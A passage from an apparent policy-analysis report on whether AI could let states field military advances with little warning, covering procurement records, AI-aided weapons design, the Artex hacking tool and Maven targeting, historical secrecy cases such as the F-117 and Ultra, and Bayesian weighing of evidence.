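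Analysts can partly check purchase notices and papers against each other. If researchers publish on a technique and a military unit later asks suppliers for a system based on it, the idea has probably moved beyond the university. However, the same government can censor both sources.

### How long open sources last

Chinese authorities know that foreigners read this material. In June 2022, CSET published *Silicon Twist*, a study of the Chinese military's access to American-designed chips. In March 2023, CSET learned of changes to its access to CNKI, a large Chinese academic database, according to its *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by ChinaTalk, later named *Silicon Twist* as one of the studies that had caught Beijing's attention.

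CSET's work may have hastened restrictions that officials already wanted. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets administration about how foreign intelligence services and private investigators mine public data. A main worry was that someone could uncover a secret by combining thousands of harmless documents.

Brussee also tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries, and more than half were inaccessible from abroad. Only about 10% showed clear signs of deliberate blocking by location. Most of the other failures seemed to come from poor network links and fragmented infrastructure. Local officials make many of the decisions to block, so access varies widely between provinces. He tested government sites in general, and the PLA may treat its purchasing sites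 differently. The United States also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some of its government and military websites.

The PLA kept publishing notices. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied run to the end of 2024, and the latest notice in the House report dates from July 2026, more than three years after CSET's access to CNKI changed. The PLA probably publishes them to reach commercial companies that have not worked with it before. If it hid all the notices, those companies could not find them, and the PLA would lose potential suppliers, including some of the most innovative ones.

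Individual documents can disappear much sooner than the whole source. The requests behind *China's Military AI Wish List* are no longer online, and its authors did not cite them because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check the translations or look for details the authors overlooked. An analyst who wants to use such evidence later has to save it the day it appears.

Quietly editing a web page may be worse for analysts than deleting it, because someone who sees only the edited version may not realize that anything was removed. According to Brussee, after a 2022 United Nations report drew on Chinese government websites to describe abuses in Xinjiang, authorities removed several of the sources and later restored them without the sensitive passages. A government that knows who is reading its websites could also publish false notices to exaggerate its progress or send analysts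 after the wrong project.

Secrecy has a drawback for the state that imposes it. CSET researchers argued in TIME in 2023 that analysts without good data are more likely to assume the worst. They cited the aluminium tubes that Iraq bought before the 2003 invasion. American officials treated the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme, but their importance later proved overstated. The researchers had an interest in this argument because they had lost access to data they depended on. The argument is still plausible, and it gives a government with peaceful intentions a reason to leave some records open. A government planning a surprise would worry more about being discovered than about being overestimated.

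The record of the past few years suggests that open sources can remain useful for several years after it becomes known who reads them, but their contents become less representative. Officials are likely to withdraw the most sensitive projects first and leave those for office assistants and medical records. The number of harmless procurement notices could then rise while a secret programme is under way. Open-weight models make concealment easier, because the PLA usually needs to buy only servers or a supplier's help in building a system. A unit that already has the machines and the skills can download the next version of Qwen without issuing a notice.

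## Weapons designed with AI

Someone still has to build and test a weapon designed with AI, so it leaves more for other states to notice than a model running on an army's own servers. But AI could give them less warning by speeding up the visible work or replacing some of it with simulation.

### Stages and their traces

Most weapons programmes go through the stages below, though these often overlap.

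| Stage | What AI can help to speed up | What an outsider might observe |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Literature searches, comparison of options | Budget lines, research papers, specialists who stop publishing |
| Simulation | Running and comparing virtual designs | Purchases of large computers, but hardly anything about their use |
| Component tests | Choice of tests, analysis of results | Test stands, unusual orders for materials |
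| Prototype | Preparing a design for 3D printing | New suppliers, an unfamiliar object outdoors |
| Full trials | Planning and data analysis | Closed airspace, launches, radio signals, wreckage |
| Production | Scheduling, paperwork, inspection of parts | Factories, hiring, bulk orders |
| Delivery | Maintenance plans, training material | New shelters, crews in training, exercises |

AI helps most in the first two stages, which are already the hardest for outsiders to observe. Open governments reveal some of this early work in their published budgets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which develops and produces American nuclear weapons, asked Congress for $100 million for a new "futures program" in its 2027 budget request. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang 2026) finds hints of three new designs in the request, two of which may match studies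 at or before the concept stage. Analysts of a closed state would probably have to wait for a test or a prototype.

### Results and announcements

Much of what the American weapons laboratories have published about AI concerns their plans. NNSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos. A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) still listed faster weapons design, experiments and production as benefits that further investment would bring, and it gave no measured savings.

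The best-documented result is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. The laboratories designed it with AI and supercomputers and made it by 3D printing. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a proving ground in Utah. NNSA (2026) calls the process 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Aerospace Testing International reports that it took five months instead of about two years, or roughly five times faster. NNSA does not separate AI's share of the savings from that of 3D printing and faster computers. Aires Tide is a demonstrator that nobody intends to mass-produce, so the result is not evidence of how quickly a factory could make a real weapon.

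Other reports of time savings have similar limits. An official at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the lab's El Capitan supercomputer is about 20 times as fast as the previous machine and makes three-dimensional design work much quicker, but this is a gain from computing in general. The American company CoAspire planned to have the first fuselages, wings and fins of a new cruise missile within 10 weeks and complete missiles in ground tests within 14. A supplier's account in Defense and Munitions reports that a successful flight test followed and credits digital design tools and 3D printing. At General Dynamics Electric Boat, which builds submarines, an AI pilot project cut a planning task from 160 hours to under ten minutes, but building a submarine still takes years.

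Faster production does not necessarily involve AI. NNSA's head, Williams (2026), told Congress that in 2025 his agency completed the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early and the first unit of a major part of the W80-4 warhead 18 months early. Salem (2026) reports in *NNSA shifting to a “culture of urgency” and “production mindset”* that he had described a shift from a scientific to a production mindset in January. An analyst who saw a foreign arms factory running ahead of schedule would likewise find it hard to tell whether the cause was AI, money or new management.

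### The undersea-sensing argument

The fear that AI will shorten warning times rests less on these early results than on the possibility that AI will speed up science. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The field would then advance as far between 2030 and 2040 as it otherwise would in a century.

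The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. In a scenario where AI speeds up research, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the last submarine's retirement before that submarine first deploys. A navy could not replace its submarines fast enough to keep up.

Pruet and colleagues add that major advances have needed many scientists and large investments, which gave other states some idea of what was coming. If AI could make such advances inside a data centre "with minimal observability", the traditional warning signs would become less useful.

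They present both the tenfold rate and the hidden discoveries as possibilities, and acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea that its models will transform defence research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos, makes a similar argument that current American defence plans cannot by themselves protect the country against new AI-enabled threats. Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so neither independently supports the other.

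Sanchez (2026) also directly challenges the submarine example in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar, can improve detection. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's own noise. He expects gradual gains and considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. The South China Morning Post reports on a Chinese defence study with a much more alarming conclusion, but the system in that study relies on data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar. To watch a whole ocean with it, a navy would need a great deal of equipment that other states could notice.

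Sanchez's forecast would be less reliable if AI sped up physics tenfold, because the important sensor might not exist yet. Pruet and colleagues mention better superconductors, which could make magnetic detection of submarines more practical, but report no confirmed breakthrough. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about the future pace of discovery, on which there is little evidence so far.

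### How much warning would remain

Even if research became ten times as fast, weapons would not arrive ten times as soon. The length of a programme is the sum of its stages, each divided by its own speed-up:

total time = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

Suppose a programme takes ten years: four for concept and simulation, two for component tests and a prototype, and four for trials, production and training. If AI makes concept and simulation ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.4 years. A rival that first notices the programme when component tests begin still gets six years of warning, the same as before. A rival that used to learn of such projects earlier, from research papers or hiring, would lose up to 3.6 years of warning.

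If component tests and prototypes also become five times as fast, roughly the saving reported for Aires Tide, the total falls to 4.8 years, and the rival that watches only for hardware gets 4.4 years of warning instead of six. Quicker prototypes therefore matter more to that rival than quicker research. The figures are invented, and real stages overlap, but the calculation shows why a tenfold gain in science does not imply a tenfold loss of warning. Even so, six years may be enough to notice a new sensor but too little to replace a submarine fleet.

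Manufacturing is the clearest example of a stage that better models have not removed. NNSA requested $4.9 billion for 2027 to restore its ability to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, according to Liang. The W87-1 will be the first modern American warhead made entirely from new parts. Its designers already have some of the world's fastest computers, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science & Technology on a Mission* (2026) still lists the warhead's planned first production date as fiscal year 2033.

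Once factories deliver new weapons, armed forces must learn to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. He was talking about AI in general, but the point also applies to new weapons, which need trained crews and maintenance staff. Improvements that need no new hardware can avoid much of this delay.

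### Simulation in place of trials

A state could keep the visible stages of weapons development short by testing less. Nuclear warheads are the best evidence that this is possible. As of January 2026, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. Scientists had maintained the warheads with the help of simulations, smaller experiments and records of more than a thousand past explosions. *NNSA's Williams* (Salem, 2026) reported that any return to testing was a decision for President Trump.

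Records of past weapons tests are a large part of the reason simulation works. A simulation is most dependable when its designers can compare it with measurements of similar weapons. Los Alamos wants to use its own weapons-testing data to build AI models, and a state without such data would have less to train its models on. Even a state that has the data would be less sure of a design that differed greatly from anything it had tested.

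The American laboratories have excellent simulations but still want more flight tests. Engineers at Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, fired a rocket to measure the conditions that parts of a new weapon would face. The results replaced estimates in their models, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*. Sandia Lab News presents AI and 3D printing as ways to increase the pace of flight testing. These laboratories don't need to hide their flights, so they may want more of them than a secret programme would accept, but their choice suggests that simulation and testing still work best together.

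Skipping trials has a cost that can be estimated. If a missile succeeds in all of n independent trials, its makers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This upper limit is 63% after three successes, 26% after ten, and just under 10% after about thirty. Good simulations can justify more confidence than these figures suggest, but only about the faults they represent. The first production F-117, an American stealth aircraft, crashed on take-off in 1982 because of a mix-up in the pitch and yaw controls. Even a perfect simulation of how the aircraft reflected radar would not have revealed this fault.

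How reliable a weapon must be depends on its intended use. A commander who launches hundreds of cheap drones can accept many failures, but they would be unacceptable in a single strike meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, because the enemy could retaliate with a few surviving missiles. Cheap weapons and modest changes to existing designs are therefore the most likely to reach troops with little visible testing. A cautious state would most want to test a weapon before deploying it if that weapon could upset the nuclear balance.

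A state can also look for tests that attract less attention. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes how Sandia collected some of its Aires Tide data by dropping a scaled-down version from a balloon. To a distant observer, a balloon over a desert could as easily belong to weather researchers, whereas the long flight of a ballistic missile is hard to mistake for anything except a space launch.

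### The F-117 stealth aircraft

The F-117 is the best-known case of a country building, flying and fielding a major weapon before admitting that it existed. The aircraft's design began with a better method of calculation. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a mathematical account of how waves scatter from sharp edges, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971. A mathematician at Lockheed realised that the method could predict how strongly a whole aircraft would reflect radar. Richelson (2013), who compiled declassified documents on the programme, notes that the Soviet air force had neither classified nor used the work.

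The Air Force decided to develop the F-117 in late 1978, and the aircraft first flew in June 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). By October 1983, 59 months after the programme began, a unit had ten aircraft and was ready for operations. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 until five years later, on 10 November 1988.

During those five years the aircraft flew only at night from Tonopah, a remote base in Nevada. Passenger jets took most of the base's 2,500 staff to work on Mondays and home on Fridays, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993). Their families knew not to ask where they had been. The pilots also flew an older aircraft, the A-7, which gave their unit an ordinary-looking purpose. After an F-117 crashed in California in 1986, the Air Force closed the area and kept even firefighters away. It also planted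 pieces of a different aircraft at a crash site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Yet the stealth fighter was never much of a secret. In a 1991 article for Air University, Jim Cunningham traced the press reports. A trade newspaper mentioned a small stealth fighter in June 1975, three years before the Air Force decided to develop the F-117. In 1976 *Aviation Week* reported that Lockheed had won the contract for a demonstrator. In August 1980 the Secretary of Defense confirmed that the United States was working on stealth. *Aviation Week* reported funding for 20 aircraft in 1981. After the 1986 crash, newspapers described the base and put the number of operational aircraft at about 50, roughly twice the true figure.

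The press was much less successful with the details. Most published drawings showed smooth curves, but the F-117 consists of flat panels set at angles. A plastic model with the wrong shape and name, F-19, became a best-seller in 1985, and members of Congress passed one around at a hearing. Reporters never established which radar-absorbing materials the aircraft used. Even the correct outline might not have helped an enemy much. The Air Force gave it to analysts who knew nothing else secret about the aircraft, and the analysts greatly overestimated how visible the aircraft was to radar.

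Soviet intelligence may have known more than the public about American stealth programmes. According to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, a 1988 CIA memo, *US Stealth Programs and Technology*, judged that the Soviets probably understood the programmes well, partly from the Western press. But the press was unreliable on what the aircraft looked like. A 1985 American intelligence estimate included a drawing from *Aviation Week*, marked top secret, that turned out to be badly wrong.

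Secrecy also limited what the Air Force could do with the F-117. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it to bomb Libya, but the Secretary of Defense was reluctant to reveal the aircraft. Its first major test came in the 1991 Gulf War. Pilots who had trained for years still told one another on the first night that they hoped stealth would work. They flew 1,300 missions without losing an aircraft, but Congress's auditors later found that 41% to 60% of their bombs had hit, not the 80% the Defense Department had claimed. If such a well-tested aircraft could fall that far short of official claims, a commander should be very cautious about one that has flown only in simulation.

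By then, Iraq had known about the F-117 for more than two years and still could not stop it. Early warning of a new weapon is of limited use to a state that lacks the technical details or the means to respond.

A programme like Tonopah would be harder to hide today. In the 1980s few governments could take detailed pictures of a remote base from space, but now anyone can buy them. A workforce of 2,500 would own mobile phones that record where they go, and a passer-by could put a video of a crash online before soldiers sealed off the site. But an uncrewed aircraft does not need a group of pilots with a cover story, and a small one can stay indoors until it flies.

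Much of what outsiders learned about the F-117 came from trade magazines, newspapers and Congress. Observers of a closed state would have to rely more on other sources, such as satellites. In 1986 an industry newsletter reported that American satellites had photographed a Soviet aircraft that some analysts took for a stealth prototype, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted*. Such a photograph could show an unusual aircraft on the ground but not how well it would evade radar.

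## Military gains delivered as software

An armed force can become stronger by copying a hacking program onto its servers, connecting a better AI model to software its staff already use, or loading new code into drones it already owns. Unlike a new missile, which eventually needs a factory and usually a physical trial, these gains may leave no trace that outsiders can find until the force uses them. Even then, outsiders may misjudge the cause.

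### Cyber operations

The hacking tool Artex shows how little a cyber force has to acquire. A Chinese engineer published it in the summer of 2026 as a way for organisations to test their own defences. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents carry out the steps, from scouting a network to copying its data. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Artex can use any language model. An operator can therefore upgrade it by switching to a newer model.

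The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and defenders, so an exposed panel is an ambiguous sign. The count also misses any panel behind a firewall.

A state that built its own tool could expose even less before an attack. It might use a model like Claude Mythos to find unknown flaws in foreign software, and nothing would change in the target's systems until the state exploited one. Breaking in early to prepare for a later attack is riskier because defenders may find the intruders, though that can take years. In February 2024, US agencies announced that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American networks for at least five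 years.

Investigators usually have to infer whether attackers used AI from the traces they left behind. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, recommends looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Speed is the most obvious clue. The FBI found that some intruders using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Malicious software can also contain direct evidence. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites LAMEHUG, a program that requests new code from a language model during an attack.

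The best evidence comes from the attackers' own machines or from the company that supplies the model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group's control server occasionally exposed its files, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that, a year earlier than the CrowdStrike case, Anthropic had discovered suspected Chinese state hackers using its Claude Code program against about 30 organisations. A model supplier can read its users' requests, so it doesn't have to guess whether AI was used from the speed of an attack.

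All of these methods can fail. Ordinary scripts also work faster than people. The summary of the FBI's October 2026 advisory, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*, describes a campaign that used automated scanning and large networks of hijacked computers but does not mention AI. CISA states that tools like Artex do not change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they exploit. An investigator who has only the victim's logs may therefore see familiar methods at high speed, which could come from AI, better scripts or a larger team. Attackers can also slow their agents down to look human.

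Suppliers' records don't cover models that attackers run on their own machines, and attackers can split a task among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that outsiders will learn less about the most sophisticated attacks as open-weight models improve. CrowdStrike obtained its transcripts because the attackers were careless, so the best-documented cases are probably a poor guide to what careful states do.

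### The breaches of US agencies

In December 2026, US officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex to break into government networks (summarised in Constantin 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The targets included an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture.

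The officials claim that the hackers used Artex, that they had links to China, and that AI made a difference. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A trace of Artex is weak evidence of a Chinese operation, since criminals also use the tool and anyone could download it. Pavithran points out in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that the FBI's alert of 13 November neither connected Artex to these breaches nor blamed China. Microsoft had linked the tool to a China-aligned group, but that does not show that the same group attacked the agencies. China denied involvement.

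On the third claim, officials said AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. A larger team of hackers could have done the same without AI. The officials may have classified evidence that settles the matter, and they had become more confident since the first reports appeared in November. But the public evidence that Chinese hackers use Artex in general is stronger than the public evidence for any claim about how much AI contributed to these breaches. The number of agencies affected is also unknown. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not disclose it.

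Artex is also a poor guide to the best tools a state might have. It makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, although defenders may not react in time. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, told Nextgov that Artex's speed reduces its stealth and depth. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), also in Nextgov, reports, however, that Amazon executives say attackers can blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) says that public tools let a highly capable attacker keep its own in reserve. The attacks of late 2026 therefore indicate a minimum for Chinese capabilities, and the true level could be much higher.

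### Intelligence and targeting

AI for intelligence and targeting can reach forces through software that staff already use. The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to its growing volume of data (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025, *Code, Command, and Conflict*). Its early models identified objects in surveillance footage. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, now combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and assign targets. Connecting a better language model to the system changes little that an outsider could see.

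The system was not secret. Eight days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a photographer took a picture of a National Guard official looking at its screen in Virginia. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with the system's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

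Everyone could see the tempo of the strikes, but not how much AI contributed to it. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that credits AI with part of the first day's total of targets. David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, counted about 150 targets in its first 24 hours. Precision weapons improved greatly between those wars, and the two counts may not define a target in the same way. Planners can also compile the first day's targets months ahead. After that day, the Iran campaign averaged about 400 targets a day, which may be a better measure of how fast the staff could find new ones, but that average also depends on the number of aircraft, the supply of weapons and how willing commanders were to accept mistakes.

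One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

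Amodei's answer is plausible because a supplier may not see how the armed forces use its model on their classified networks. A military user might ask Claude to translate a message, summarise a report or rank a list of targets, and the damage would look the same in each case. The military's own logs could show which of these happened. Iranian investigators had only the remains of the building and the weapon, so they would have found it even harder than Anthropic to work out what the model did.

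Forces can also use targeting software without the public knowing. In April 2024, about six months into the war in Gaza, the Israeli magazine +972 revealed, citing intelligence officers, that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants there. Forces that rely on a foreign commercial service have less control over disclosure. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic discovered an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

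### Updates to weapons already in service

A software update can change how well a weapon works without changing its appearance. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and small rounding errors had put its time calculation off by a third of a second. The missile travelled more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. The Army had released corrected software nine days earlier, according to a 1992 report by Congress's General Accounting Office, but the copy for Dhahran arrived the day after the attack.

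The same problem is more serious with drones. A remotely controlled drone sends video to an operator, who picks a target and orders the attack. An autonomous drone selects the target itself. The two can have the same body, camera, radio and processor, and may differ only in whether a few lines of code require the operator's command before an attack.

Observing a drone in use reveals more about its autonomy than examining its hardware, but does not always settle whether it is autonomous. A drone that depends on radio commands will usually fail if an enemy jams the link. One that continues to its target could be autonomous, but it could also have locked on to something its operator chose before the jamming began, or be taking commands through a fibre-optic cable, as many drones in Ukraine do.

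In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed a way around this difficulty. A state would keep evidence that a person had controlled each attack, instead of trying to prove that the weapon could not act by itself. The records might include the video the operator saw, the commands and the names of those responsible. The state would calculate a *hash* from each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and an international organisation would hold the hashes. If another state questioned an attack, the organisation could request that one record and check it against the stored hash, so the attacking state would not have to reveal its other operations.

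The proposal makes it hard to rewrite a record after the event, but it does not prevent a state from making a false record or leaving out an attack. It applies to weapons that a state has already used, so a state could obey the rules for years while keeping an autonomous version of the software ready for a major war.

Later work has tried to address how easily states can change software. Mittelsteadt argued in *AI Verification* (2021) for continuous checks as well as inspections, since a state could load different code after inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that agreements could restrict physical features or observable behaviour instead of software. A limit on the number of small armed drones would be easier to check than a rule about their code, but it would also restrict drones under full human control, a serious drawback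 for armed forces that depend on them. All these ideas need the inspected state's consent, so they are of little use to a government that wants to monitor an unwilling rival.

### From installation to effective use

Forces have to do more than install new software to field it, and they may still use it badly afterward. The resulting delays give outsiders time to notice the new software, particularly when it has to work with old equipment. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters in July 2023 because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. Finished aircraft were parked at the factory in Texas, where a satellite could photograph them but could not show what was wrong with the code. Deliveries resumed a year later with an incomplete version of the software that was good enough for training but not for combat.

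Maven started much faster but then took years to develop. Analysts were using its first models on drone footage by December 2017, eight months after the project began. In 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the later system in a series of live-fire exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In a 2024 CSET study, Probasco reported that a targeting team of about 20 people in the corps could match the output of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The large campaign in Iran came almost nine years after the project started. A foreign analyst who followed the exercises and read that study would have had good warning of faster American targeting.

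Early use did not mean the system worked well. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Models trained on one landscape or type of camera can make mistakes with another, so developers need data from real operations. A state at peace can collect some data from patrols and exercises, but it may not learn how its models cope with an enemy that hides, jams and deceives. Fighting a smaller war would provide better data, and would also give other states a chance to study the software's effects.

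Commanders must also decide how far to trust the output. They may lose much of the speed if staff check every recommendation, but with too little checking they may act on errors, which is one explanation for the Minab strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as designed, and that people may have been unable to keep up. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. A rival that judged American software by the number of targets it produced would have overestimated what the software could achieve.

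Once a force has a platform and trained users, later gains can arrive much sooner. The Pentagon began rolling out AI agents on its GenAI.mil service in December 2025. By May, its leaders were saying that staff used them to finish weeks of work in hours, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026). This is the leaders' own account, and office work is easier to change than combat. Even so, Maven's nine years are probably a poor guide to how long it would take to put a better model into the existing system. Outsiders get the most warning when a military platform is first built, and may get hardly any before a major improvement to it.

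A rough calculation suggests that a military could also hide the computing power needed to run models for a whole force. Suppose that 10,000 staff each have an agent that writes 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and that a server with eight H100s can produce 5,000 tokens a second for many users at once. The force needs 100 servers, or 800 H100s, which draw about 0.8 megawatts. A model that takes ten times as much computation would need 8 megawatts, still below the size at which satellites begin to find data centres reliably. These speeds are assumptions, but the force could also spread the servers across many bases to make them harder to find. A force running millions of agents at once would have more trouble hiding its servers.

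These limits affect cyber units least. They can practise indoors against copies of foreign networks, need few operators, and do not have to integrate new code into aircraft. Forces that depend on drones or on large targeting staffs have to train many people, and some of that training happens outdoors.

### Allied codebreaking in the Second World War

Codebreaking gave Britain and its allies a military advantage in the Second World War. The effects were visible throughout the war, but the Allies kept their source secret for decades. Germany encrypted much of its radio traffic with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. From 1940, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read a growing share of the messages. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

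German commanders could see that Allied ships and aircraft kept finding their submarines and supply convoys. The losses were an ambiguous sign of codebreaking, because radar, spies, aerial reconnaissance and radio direction-finding could also explain them. After the Royal Navy sank or captured a series of German supply ships in the summer of 1941, the German navy investigated and wrongly concluded that Enigma was still secure.

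The Allies worked hard to keep the other explanations believable. Special units delivered decrypted messages to a few commanders and kept copies from circulating. Commanders were not supposed to act on a message unless the enemy could attribute the action to another source. Before attacking a convoy in the Mediterranean, the Allies often flew an aircraft where its crews would see it. In 1941 the Admiralty even decided to leave two of the German supply ships alone, but British warships came across them by chance.

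This restraint meant giving up some opportunities, though people have exaggerated how many. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), the book that made Ultra widely known, former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham claimed that Churchill had known the Luftwaffe would bomb Coventry in November 1940 and had let it happen to protect the source. Historians have since rejected the story because the decrypts did not identify the city in time.

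Bletchley Park employed about 9,000 people by early 1945. If each had had even a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the work, someone would almost certainly have exposed it within a year. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, did pass decrypts to the Soviet Union, but the Soviets were also fighting Germany and kept the secret, so the leak did not destroy the advantage. Wartime loyalty and censorship helped keep the secret from everyone else, and a peacetime project might have neither.

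The advantage also depended on the enemy's equipment staying the same. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for most of the rest of the year. The navy made the change as a precaution, without knowing that anyone had broken the old system. A state with a secret AI advantage could lose it in the same way, for example if a rival replaced vulnerable software during routine maintenance. That gives the state a reason to use the advantage early and fully. Doing so would make the effects easier to notice, but in a short war it might not matter if the enemy worked out the cause a month later.

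## Judging ambiguous evidence and acting on it

The German naval investigators of 1941 had real evidence of Allied codebreaking and still reached the wrong conclusion. A government that sees a possible sign of a software breakout has a similar problem. It must decide how much to change its view because of the sign, and whether it is then sure enough to act.

### Updating on a sign

The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. The rule is

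odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a rival has a breakout under way. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The analyst then learns that the rival has ordered a large batch of chips, which is twice as likely if there is a breakout as if there isn't. The odds rise from 2 to 98 to 4 to 98, a probability of 3.9%. Three independent signs of this strength would multiply the original odds by eight and bring the probability to 14%. A single sign that is fifty times as likely under a breakout, perhaps a test report from an informant with a good record, would raise it from 2% to about 50%.

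The figure of 14% is too high if the signs have a shared cause. A state that expands its AI facilities will order chips, sign an electricity contract and hire engineers, whether for an army or a commercial cloud service. Suppose that 80% of states with a breakout expand in this way, that 40% of other states do too, and that every expansion produces all three signs. The contract and the hiring then add nothing once the analyst knows about the chips. The likelihood ratio for all three signs is still two, and the probability is still 3.9%. Several newspaper stories that rely on the same anonymous official have the same weakness.

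A likelihood ratio also applies to only one question. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, an alarm from a power meter was excellent evidence of training, but its ratio for a military breakout could be close to one. For many signs, the ratio is unknown. Nobody has counted how often military hackers visit AI companies for harmless reasons, so any ratio for the visits to Zhipu would be a guess.

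The starting probability is also hard to estimate, though for nuclear weapons there is at least a historical record. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) assume a 5% chance each year that some state secretly tries to build a bomb. This comes from giving a 0.5% chance to each of about ten states that know how to produce the material but have not built weapons. As a check, they count four secret programmes that came to light after 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 6% a year, though the count cannot include undiscovered programmes.

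Software breakouts have no comparable list of past cases, so one careful analyst might start from 0.5% and another from 10%. After the same three independent signs, the first would reach 4% and the second 47%.

### False alarms

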